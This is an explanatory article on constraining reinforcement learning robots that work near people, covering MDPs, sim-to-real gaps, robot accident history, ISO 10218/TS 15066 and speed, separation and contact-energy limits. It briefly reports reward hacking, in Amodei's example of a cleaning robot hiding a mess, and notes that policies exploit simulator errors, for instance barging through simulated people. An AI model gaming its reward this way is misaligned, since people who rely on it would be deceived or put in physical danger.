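# Reinforcement learning agents that work around people: setting and enforcing limits on their behaviour

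## Why a place shared with people differs from a video game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The method became famous through games such as Go and the Atari titles, where agents reached superhuman play. Engineers now also apply it to robot arms, walking machines and industrial plants, where a bad trial can injure someone or wreck equipment. An agent that works around people therefore needs limits on what it may do and a way to enforce them.

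### The learning problem

Textbooks write the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of actions the agent can take. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns a state into an action, and the agent looks for the policy

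$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ when $\pi$ chooses every action.

Under this objective, the best policy is the one with the largest average sum of discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A harm that shows up late, such as slow wear on a gearbox, therefore hardly affects the sum.

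The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state. A chessboard very nearly meets this condition, but a still photograph of a moving hand fails to meet it because it does not show which way the hand is going.

The agent starts with no information about $p$ or $r$ and has to learn by acting. This requires exploration, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one found so far because their outcomes are informative. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Without exploration, an agent settles for the first tolerable behaviour it finds, but exploring means it will sometimes, by design, do things whose consequences nobody has checked.

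### A robot arm and a heating plant

The first recurring example is a robot arm that takes a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for this job in simulation. The state consists of nine numbers: the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity, each along three axes. The action is a small displacement of the gripper. The reward increases for reaching the object and touching the hand gently, and decreases for hard contact and jerky motion. The discount factor is 0.99, and each attempt lasts at most 150 steps. The paper then tests the policy on a real arm in 360 handovers with 12 people, with a separate safety filter between the policy and the motors. Because the state includes the gripper's velocity but not the hand's, it satisfies the Markov assumption only while the person holds still.

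The other example, a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, is slower and larger. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets targets for the network, which has two gas engines that make heat and electricity together, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes the agent picks one of three settings for each of the four components, 81 combinations in all, and simpler local controllers operate the pumps and valves. The reward combines energy and maintenance costs with penalties for missed temperatures and frequent switching. The discount factor matters a good deal here because a day has 480 three-minute steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, electricity costs a day ahead would count for less than 1% of their full weight. The agent failed to exploit price swings,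 and Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to a discount factor that undervalued the future, along with missing forecasts and the weighting of the reward.

### Which assumptions fail

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent exploring an Atari game can at worst lose some score, while a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. They illustrated five safety problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect), cover up a mess to collect the reward for a clean floor (reward hacking), experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry harsh habits from a factory floor into an office (distributional shift). The fifth problem was oversight, because people cannot judge every action an agent takes. The paper posed questions and proposed experiments,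 mostly in toy environments, but reported no field data.

Three years later, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, drew up a more practical list of what keeps the method out of real systems:

- training from fixed logs that an earlier controller produced
- learning on the real system from few samples
- large numbers of continuous observations and actions
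- safety constraints that the agent should never, or hardly ever, break
- partial observation, and systems that change or behave randomly
- rewards that nobody has fully specified, or that mix several aims
- operators who want to understand the policy
- decisions fast enough for the machine's control cycle
- long or unknown delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) combined mild versions of several of these difficulties in one simulated task, and two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly. The list of difficulties includes people only as operators who want explanations, and leaves out the person standing next to the robot.

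#### Mistakes without a reset

A game restarts after a loss, and training software relies on this to begin each episode from a state that the experimenter controls. The heating network runs continuously and cannot be reset, so a real trial begins from whatever temperatures the tanks have. The lack of a reset matters far more when a person is within reach, because an injury such as a crushed finger cannot be undone.

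The formula above maximises an average, so it can favour a policy that occasionally injures people. Suppose a careless policy saves a second on every handover but injures a finger once in 10,000 handovers. If the designers value the second at 1 and the injury at −5,000, the careless policy scores half a point more per handover on average, and an agent that maximises reward correctly will adopt it. A larger penalty lowers the injury rate the agent will accept, but the agent still trades injuries against time saved. A requirement that must hold at every moment has to be built into the problem in some other way.

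Learning has the same flaw as the finished policy. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* that a model-free agent, which learns from outcomes without building a model of its surroundings, cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Designers usually respond by hard-coding an escape. For example, a helicopter's software overrides the policy and climbs whenever the ground gets close. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubted that it would work for an agent running, for example, a power grid.

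#### Few trials, and expensive ones

Standard algorithms are designed as if experience were almost effortless to collect. In their 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave each algorithm 30,000 episodes per task. If each episode were a one-minute handover from a robot to a person, someone would have to receive objects for 500 hours. There is also usually only one robot, so copies can't be trained in parallel, and it can't run faster than real time.

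Logs from the existing controller are of limited help, because a careful controller rarely enters unusual states and almost never violates safety limits. The logs therefore contain the least data about the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. For this reason almost everyone turns to simulation, which has a drawback of its own.

#### Late and partial sensing

In many games, the screen shows nearly everything that matters, at the moment it happens. In a real system, the Markov assumption fails because sensors miss part of the state and signals arrive late. Each heat store in Darmstadt has three temperature sensors, but the water inside settles in layers, so the agent can only estimate how much heat is left. No sensor measures the wear in a robot's joints. During a delay of a tenth of a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres, so the robot's arm steers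 towards where the hand was.

Agents seem to cope better with late rewards than with late observations or actions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed all three for agents that balanced a pole or walked in simulation. Performance fell as observations or actions came later, over a range of up to 20 steps, but rewards had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance dropped much. Performance also fell markedly when sensors froze at one value or dropped out. The common remedy is to give the policy a stretch of recent history instead of a single snapshot. This recovers the direction of a moving hand but doesn't help if no camera can see the hand.

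#### Equipment that changes with age

The function $p$ is supposed to stay the same, but motors wear, pipes clog, and maintenance crews swap in grippers of a different weight. To see how much such changes matter, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues altered the simulated hardware after training, for example by lengthening a pole, stiffening joints or changing the friction. In many cases the policy failed completely.

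They also varied the hardware during training, including in cycles that imitate gradual decline followed by repair. The wider the range of variation, the more slowly the agents learned. Engineers can therefore train agents to tolerate ageing, though more slowly, if they guess its range correctly. In a plant, they have to anticipate more than wear. Lademann and colleagues mention added components and new electricity tariffs, either of which can mean adapting the simulator and training again. As the machine changes, the results of a safety test done at installation gradually stop applying to it.

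#### People who react, and who never signed up

People, unlike walls, adapt to a robot's behaviour. Gu and colleagues stress that a pedestrian and a robot in a corridor each plan around the other, so the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the policy that is still being learned. Data collected earlier therefore show how people responded to an earlier version of the robot. Agents can practise with copies of themselves instead of people, but Gu and colleagues cite findings that such agents do badly with human partners. One proposed fix was to train agents with a more varied population of artificial partners, but its inventors had evaluated it only in a virtual game.

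A maintenance worker who crosses the robot's path has not consented to take part, unlike an opponent in a game or the 12 people in the handover trials. The Markov decision process represents that worker's interests only if a designer writes a term for them, and the assumption that the reward covers everything important fails here. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over the vase in its way. It is easy to add a penalty for the vase but hard to list everything in the room that someone would mind losing, and experimenting on passers-by to complete the list is not acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide what must not happen before the agent starts to learn.

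### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulation addresses several of these difficulties because it can be reset, runs fast, and doesn't put anyone at risk. But the agent then learns the simulator's version of $p$, and the loss of performance or safety when the policy runs on the real system is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the "reality gap" from the "performance gap". The reality gap is the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the resulting difference in a given policy's performance, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected discounted reward from the formula above. The distinction is useful because nobody can eliminate the mismatch, but a robust policy can still do well despite it. However, the performance gap can miss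 safety problems because it compares only rewards. If the reward leaves out contact force, a policy can show no performance gap and still press twice as hard on a real hand as on a simulated one.

Simulators get contact wrong because real materials deform, stick and slip in ways that fast approximations leave out. Real batteries also lose voltage under load, and parts wear. Simulated people are even cruder, typically simplified figures with preset movements and a few basic reactions. Mulkana and colleagues modelled the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram, which is reasonable for computing a contact force but leaves out flinching. An agent that maximises reward will also tend to exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulated person always steps aside, the best policy is to barge through, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can be dangerous to anyone near the real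 robot.

The heating plant shows how misleading a decent model can be. Its builders calibrated the simulator until total energy use over two days came within about 6% of measurements. In simulation, the agent cost less to run than the conventional rules, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. On the real plant it cost more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the shortfall below the target temperature grew from 0.9 degrees in simulation to 3.5. The real trials lasted only three days and began from different tank temperatures, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, a model can get the totals nearly right and be wrong about the particular states that a new policy leads to.

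Other policies transfer well from simulation to the real world. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated robots with differing physical parameters, an approach known as domain randomisation. The policy ran on the real robot without further tuning, according to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Walking depends mainly on the robot's own body and the ground, which engineers can model and vary, but they have no comparable method for varying the behaviour of the people a robot works with.

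### Learned policies near people in late 2026

News about robots in workplaces often fails to distinguish three methods. In conventional control, engineers write the rule themselves, for instance "start the boiler when the tank falls below 55 degrees". In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce what people did in recorded demonstrations, with no reward and no need for exploration. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Real machines often combine these methods. The Darmstadt agent, for example, only sets targets for conventional controllers. The distinction matters because a policy that imitates people fails mainly in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, whereas one that maximises reward can also find a high-reward shortcut that no person would have shown it.

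The most prominent recent trial tested a vision-language-action model, which combines image recognition, language processing and action control (The Decoder). Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. A humanoid robot using this model picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reported that the trial was a proof of concept and that the companies had not disclosed its length or the number of attempts. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, credited a few weeks of "post-training", a term that covers further imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and said that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

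A success rate of this kind measures how often brackets end up in the right container, not how close anyone stood to the robot or how hard it would have hit them. The rate also depends heavily on the task. The same model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). In Chinese garment factories, where the company Aitu is testing robots that separate pieces of cloth, the reported 97% applies to only one product category and one type of fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

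Homes are harder for robots to work in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that were new to them. A version without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, which suggests that much of the skill came from human example. So Figure relies on reinforcement learning in simulation to teach its robots to walk, and on recorded human behaviour to teach them to fold towels and make beds.

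## Finding the hazards and setting limits on contact, speed and distance

Before a robot starts work near people, engineers carry out a risk assessment, in which they list the ways it could hurt someone and decide what to do about each. The general procedure comes from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Towards safety4.0* describes three tiers of such standards. ISO 12100 covers every kind of machine, the middle tier covers single topics such as the reliability of control systems, and the lowest tier covers one type of machine, such as industrial robots. An assessment usually produces numerical limits, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed. For a learning agent these become hard limits, which it must obey at every moment, however much reward it could earn by breaking them.

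### The assessment, step by step

The engineers begin by listing the tasks people will do near the robot and who will do them. For an arm that hands over screws, the list should include not only the person who takes the screws but also the colleague who refills the tray, the cleaner, the technician who changes the gripper, and anyone who takes a shortcut through the cell.

For each task they then list the ways the robot could strike, trap or cut someone. A robot can trap a body part against something fixed, such as a table or the floor, or between two of its own links, as Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Either way, it can do so only if it closes the gap to less than the width of the body part. A gripper that never comes within three centimetres of the table can't pin a finger, but it can still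 pin a wrist or a head. The list should also include whatever the gripper holds, since a screw can puncture a palm that the gripper alone would only nudge.

Next they rate each entry by severity and likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often someone is within reach, how often the dangerous movement occurs, and whether the person would have time to get away. The ratings are rough, but they avoid a weakness of average reward, in which time saved can offset rare injuries. In a risk assessment, a permanent injury requires a strong safeguard even if it is unlikely.

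The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation, tries to remove hazards by design before setting any limits on behaviour. It can round off the gripper's edges, choose a lighter arm, or move the table so that the robot can't pin anyone against it. Limits on speed, force and distance deal with the hazards that remain, and training and warning signs come last. iTeh's *Robots and robotic devices* reproduces the contents list of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The contents follow a similar order, from identifying hazards and tasks to eliminating hazards and reducing risk. The engineers review their list of hazards after each change, because a change can introduce new ones, as when padding a gripper makes it heavier.

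### Where the accidents happen

A hazard list based only on normal production would miss most of the danger. A researcher at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 41 robot-related deaths among American workers, and the vast majority happened during maintenance, according to Fortune (2023). *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

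Robert Williams was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was malfunctioning, so he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

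A fence that cuts the power when someone opens it solves part of the problem, but people climb over fences. Kenji Urada did so at a Japanese plant in 1981 to repair an arm, accidentally set it moving, and died while colleagues who didn't know the controls looked on. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. He apparently thought the back end of the robot was safe, and it crushed him. Posch, who recounts both deaths, attributes such behaviour to human nature. Picking up scrap therefore belongs on an assessor's list of tasks, together with the route people will really take.

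In several later deaths, a robot stopped, someone went in to deal with a fault or a sensor, and the robot started again. ISHN reports that in Alabama in 2016 a robot restarted abruptly and killed Regina Elsea, 20, who had gone in with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old American in December 2024. Entrance sensors stopped the robot when he went in to clean a sensor, and a co-worker who didn't know he was still inside then reset it from the control panel.

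A similar accident happened on 21 September 2026 at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea. Two workers entered the cell of a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods, to look into a fault. One came out, assumed the other had too, and pressed the reset button, according to a company filing that NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) summarises. The arm pinned the other man against the floor, 서울신문 reported in *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), and he died four days later. The labour ministry found that nobody had locked out and tagged the machine, and that the victim normally drove a forklift, according to the broadcaster KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026). Police and the ministry were still investigating at the end of September.

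Other cases are less informative. In 2025 a robotic dough machine at Palermo's Pizza in Wisconsin crushed Robert Cherone, but NDTV reported that it was unclear how he had become trapped.

None of these accounts mentions a learned policy, and the remedy for restart accidents, lockout, doesn't involve learning either. Everyone who enters a machine first locks its power switch in the off position with a personal padlock. If anything, lockout is more important with a learning agent. The agent at the Darmstadt heating plant, for instance, could call for a gas engine to start while a technician has it open.

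### A path that nobody has written down

A learned policy complicates the assessment mainly because nobody knows the robot's path in advance. An ordinary industrial robot repeats one programmed movement, so an integrator can follow the path, find the places where it could pin someone, and measure the force there.

People also rely on robots to repeat their movements, sometimes fatally. In 2018 a 63-year-old American worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the fix. The worker watched two complete cycles and stepped in during the third, and a descending robot struck the worker's head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. Watching was a poor safeguard even with programmed robots. If an arm adjusts its approach to every hand it detects, two harmless cycles are very little evidence that the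 third will be safe.

The assessor therefore has to start with every position the joints allow, at every speed the motors allow, and treat each link as something that could hit or trap a person. The resulting list is long, and much of it describes movements the policy will never make. Engineers can shorten it by restricting the robot itself, for instance with mechanical stops that keep the elbow away from a wall. They can't safely shorten it just because the policy never went near the wall in testing, since the next round of training may change that.

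For the same reason, much of the earlier research doesn't carry over to learning robots that work beside people. Thumm and colleagues note that most methods with formal safety guarantees assumed a path fixed in advance, a person who stands still, or contact only at the gripper. All three assumptions can fail within one handover.

### What ISO 10218:2025 covers

The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 addresses manufacturers and Part 2 addresses integrators, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. Part 2 matters more for shared workplaces, because an arm holding a blade is more dangerous than the same arm holding a sponge. The new version of Part 2 explicitly covers the workpieces, the intended use and the safeguarding, which the 2011 version covered only by implication, according to Machine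 Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Its scope also includes maintenance, as ISO's *Robotics* (2025) states, which deserves emphasis given the accident record.

The revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 took over the requirements for robots that manufacturers intend for collaborative use, according to The Robot Report, and Part 2 deals with the finished application. TS 15066 had listed four ways for a robot and a person to share a space:

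- safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while the person is in the workspace
- hand guiding, in which the person leads the arm
- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps enough distance to stop before the person can reach it
- power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below thresholds of pain and injury

A robot that keeps moving on its own near people must use speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, or both. Thumm and colleagues worked from the final draft of Part 2, dated April 2024. That draft's rules for power and force limiting allow a moving robot to touch someone if the initial impact and any sustained pressure both stay within limits on force, pressure or energy.

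Part 1 also introduces two classes of robot. Class 1 is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Their control systems can meet a lower reliability level, usually level b on a scale from a to e. According to IBF Solutions, nearly all other industrial robots fall into Class 2 and face the usual, stricter requirements.

Part 1 of the standard does not apply to healthcare robots, household products, or service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A robot that delivers linen along a hospital corridor therefore needs a different standard, even if its arm and policy were taken from a factory robot.

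### How far away the robot has to stay

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a quantity called the protective separation distance. TS 15066 defines it as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace, in the wording that Certifico reproduces. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

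$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The formula adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot stops. The system takes a reaction time $T_r$ to begin braking, and the robot then takes a stopping time $T_s$ to stop.

The person keeps walking through both, so their contribution is

$$S_h = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h(t)\,dt.$$

If the system can't measure the person's speed, it uses a default of 1.6 metres per second, and the integral becomes $1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$. The robot travels at its full speed $v_r$ during the reaction time, so $S_r = v_r T_r$. Its speed then falls to zero as it brakes, and $S_s$ is the area under the speed curve during braking. For constant deceleration that area is a triangle, so $S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s$.

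The other terms are allowances. $C$ is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ covers error in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ covers error in the robot's position.

Suppose a robot moves towards someone at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a stop in another 0.3. Then

$$S_h = 1.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64, \quad S_r = 1.0 \times 0.1 = 0.10, \quad S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.15,$$

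which comes to 0.89 metres before allowances. If a hand can intrude 10 centimetres undetected and the position errors are 5 centimetres for the person and 1 for the robot, the distance grows to 1.05 metres.

Most of the 0.89 metres comes from the person's walking, so even a short delay adds noticeably to the distance needed. If a camera system takes another tenth of a second to register someone, the distance grows by 26 centimetres, 16 from the person and 10 from the robot. A faster robot needs more distance too, because it also takes longer to stop. With the same brakes, the robot needs 0.49 metres at 0.5 m/s and 1.92 metres at 2 m/s.

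TS 15066 allows either a fixed distance for the worst case or one that the system recalculates as the robot and the person move. A controller can also turn the formula round and look for the highest speed that the current distance $d$ permits. With braking deceleration $a$, the condition is

$$\frac{v_r^2}{2a} + v_r\left(T_r + \frac{v_h}{a}\right) + v_h T_r + C + Z_d + Z_r \le d.$$

In this form, the limit is easy to combine with a learned policy because it depends only on speed and distance, not on why the robot is moving.

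The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. According to ISO (2010), the standard's approach speeds have long been used in practice but do not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds of the example, and would reach the robot before it stopped. An assessor who expects people to hurry through a corridor should use a higher speed.

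The formula also treats a driverless vehicle as a person, so the robot slows down for every passing cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose telling the two apart with thermal cameras, which in their tests detected a person up to four metres away, and allowing vehicles to come closer. This would save time on a busy shop floor. But clothing weakens the heat signal, and if the system mistakes someone in thick overalls for a cart, the robot won't slow down as that person approaches. Mistaking a cart for a person delays the robot by only a few seconds, so the system should treat any doubtful object as a person.

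### How hard the robot may touch someone

A robot that puts a screw in someone's palm can't stay a metre away, so it needs limits on contact as well.

In the first half-second of a contact, the transient phase, the moving mass of the arm produces a short peak in force. In the quasi-static phase that follows, the motors may keep pushing. A hand that can move away (free contact) feels little beyond the peak, but a hand caught between gripper and table (clamping contact) takes the peak and then the sustained squeeze. The older literature can be confusing because TS 15066 used "transient contact" for free contact and "quasi-static contact" for clamping.

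Many robots stop when they sense a collision. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which stopping came too late to reduce the first peak in contact force much, so it mainly relieves the squeezing that follows. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

How slow follows from the energy of the impact. Let $m_R$ be the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, $m_H$ that of the body part, and $v$ the speed at which they meet. The energy available to deform skin and flesh is

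$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H},$$

and a limit $T_{\max}$ on that energy gives a limit on speed:

$$v \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T_{\max}}{\mu}}.$$

In free contact, the body part recoils, and $\mu$ is smaller than either mass. A clamped body part can't recoil, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and $\mu$ becomes $m_R$.

Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the contact point for the arm in their experiments. The draft standard gives 0.6 kilograms for a hand, close to the half-kilogram plate that Mulkana and colleagues used in simulation. The energy limit for a blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 joules, so the arm can move at up to 0.48 m/s if the hand is clamped and 1.37 m/s if it is free.

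Thumm and colleagues are stricter and count the robot's full energy in both cases. The table gives some of their energy limits, with the speed each would allow for a mass of 4.26 kilograms.

| Body part | Blunt surface, clamping or free | Thin edge, clamping | Thin edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J (0.78 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
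| Upper arm | 1.5 J (0.84 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.31 m/s) |
| Chest | 1.6 J (0.87 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.31 m/s) |
| Face | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |

The robot arm's speed limit depends on the most vulnerable body part it could hit. If someone might bend down to look into the tray, that part is the face, and the arm has to move at less than half the speed allowed when it could hit only a hand.

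Test equipment measures force, so engineers need to convert. If skin and flesh act like a spring of stiffness $K$, the energy stored at the deepest point of the contact is $F^2/2K$, and the peak force is

$$F = \sqrt{2KT}.$$

For a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, 0.49 joules corresponds to about 270 newtons. Force is proportional to the square root of energy, so halving the energy lowers the force by only 29%.

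These limits apply to the robot's part in a collision. Thumm and colleagues assume that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no speed limit on the robot can prevent such a contact. If a hand swings at 1.6 m/s into a motionless robot arm, the formula above gives a contact energy of about 0.67 joules, which is more than the limit for the hand.

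### Disputed numbers

The mass in these formulas is itself a matter of dispute. The draft of Part 2 takes half the total mass of the robot. Kirschner and colleagues, whose experiments Thumm and colleagues cite, found this incorrect and recommend the reflected mass, which is the inertia that the arm presents at a given point and in a given direction. A door illustrates the idea, since it is harder to push near the hinge than at the handle. For a contact in direction $u$,

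$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^{\top} J B^{-1} J^{\top} u},$$

where the matrix $B$ describes the inertia of the arm in its current posture and $J$ translates joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

The two methods can give quite different results. For a 20-kilogram arm, the half-mass rule gives 10 kilograms, which allows only 0.31 m/s against a clamped hand. If the reflected mass is really 4.26 kilograms, the rule is safe but slows the arm more than necessary. When an arm is almost fully stretched, however, its reflected mass along its own length can exceed half the total, and the rule then underestimates the impact.

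Using reflected mass requires knowing the direction of contact beforehand. Haddadin and colleagues, who introduced speed limits based on an injury database in 2012, assumed a known direction and a stationary person. Other researchers averaged over all directions, which gives no guarantee for the worst one. Thumm and colleagues avoid needing the direction by limiting the kinetic energy of all the links that contribute to the contact point's motion. This seems better for a learned policy, whose next contact could come from any direction.

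The draft's rule that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe is also disputed. The rule is meant for blunt surfaces, but Thumm and colleagues cite measurements in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits even under those conditions. A calculation of the contact energy supports their objection. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms carries 0.13 joules, which is already above the limit for the face. The energy stays within the limit for the hand up to a mass of about 16 kilograms.

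The older limits are least reliable for sharp edges. Researchers derived most thresholds by pressing or knocking blunt objects against volunteers until it began to hurt. Kirschner and colleagues later tested edged and pointed objects on substitutes for human tissue and found that the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage in clamping contact. That is why the table lists 0.02 joules, about a twenty-fifth of the blunt limit for the hand. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests at the German Aerospace Center with tools such as screwdrivers and knives, which the robot drove deep into soft tissue when its collision detection was off.

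For free contact, the evidence points the other way. In a follow-up study by Kirschner and colleagues, critical skin injuries appeared only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than in clamping contact. Since energy grows with the square of speed, that would mean 25 to 400 times the energy for the same mass. Thumm and colleagues use only part of this margin. Their energy limit for a thin edge against the hand is about 19 times higher for free contact than for clamping, or roughly four times the speed.

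Some caution is right, because the free-contact tests used animal dew claws in place of human skin and rely on the two behaving alike. The thresholds also measure different things. Thumm and colleagues allow a wedge to hit a free hand with 2.0 joules, four times what they allow a blunt surface, but the wedge limit marks damage to the skin, while the blunt limit marks the onset of pain. A robot that kept only to the wedge limit might therefore cause pain to a person working beside it, even if it didn't injure them.

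### The case for simple rules

Because so much is in dispute, many integrators choose one constant speed that would be safe in the worst possible collision at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes this as typical practice and notes that it lengthens the robot's working cycle.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within reach of a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed under different safety rules. It completed 6.8% when it stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base, 38.5% under a constant speed limit of 0.25 m/s, and 59.2% when it stopped at the last safe moment. It completed 92.6% under the team's own safety program, which distinguishes clamping from free contact.

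These figures are the worst case for the stop zone, because someone stood beside the robot the whole time. Where a person walks past twice a shift, the robot loses a few minutes of work a day under the same rule.

Simple rules also have fewer ways to go wrong. To distinguish clamping from free contact, a system needs the position of every body part to within a known error, the shape of the tool, and a model of every fixed object that could trap someone. Thumm and colleagues did this in a motion-tracking laboratory. In a factory, someone might leave a crate on the table that isn't in the model, and the system could then classify a clamping contact as free. A stop zone around the robot's base would still work, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. It also remains valid when the policy is retrained, because it assumes nothing about what the policy will do.

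Simple rules aren't always safe, though. Thumm and colleagues consider the stop zone provably safe under their assumptions, but not the constant speed limit of 0.25 m/s, because even a light robot with a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed.

The best argument against strict rules is that people get round them. Himmelsbach and colleagues warn that low efficiency makes people less willing to accept collaborative robots, and a robot that halts whenever someone leans over gives staff a reason to cover its sensor. An integrator can reduce that temptation by starting with the strict rule and relaxing it for particular contacts once they have been measured, such as a blunt gripper against an open palm with nothing behind it. The injury tests don't justify relaxing it for sharp tools that could pin a hand to the table, or for anything that can reach a face.

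## Finding out what people expect beyond not being hurt

A robot can obey every limit on speed, distance and force and still be hard to work beside. Suppose a robot delivers tools along a factory corridor and always keeps the 1.05 metres given by the separation formula in the earlier example. It can still drive between two people who are talking, come up behind a third, swerve for no visible reason, and carry a bare knife past someone's face. It has hurt nobody, but people will soon start blocking its path or switching it off. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) argues that current standards focus too narrowly on hardware, and that safety also has psychological and social dimensions.

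Most such complaints concern personal space and right of way, movement that people can't interpret, hazards that depend on what an object is, or local custom. Designers have to find out what people expect in each area before they can write behavioural constraints. These constraints, like hard limits, hold regardless of reward.

### Personal space and right of way

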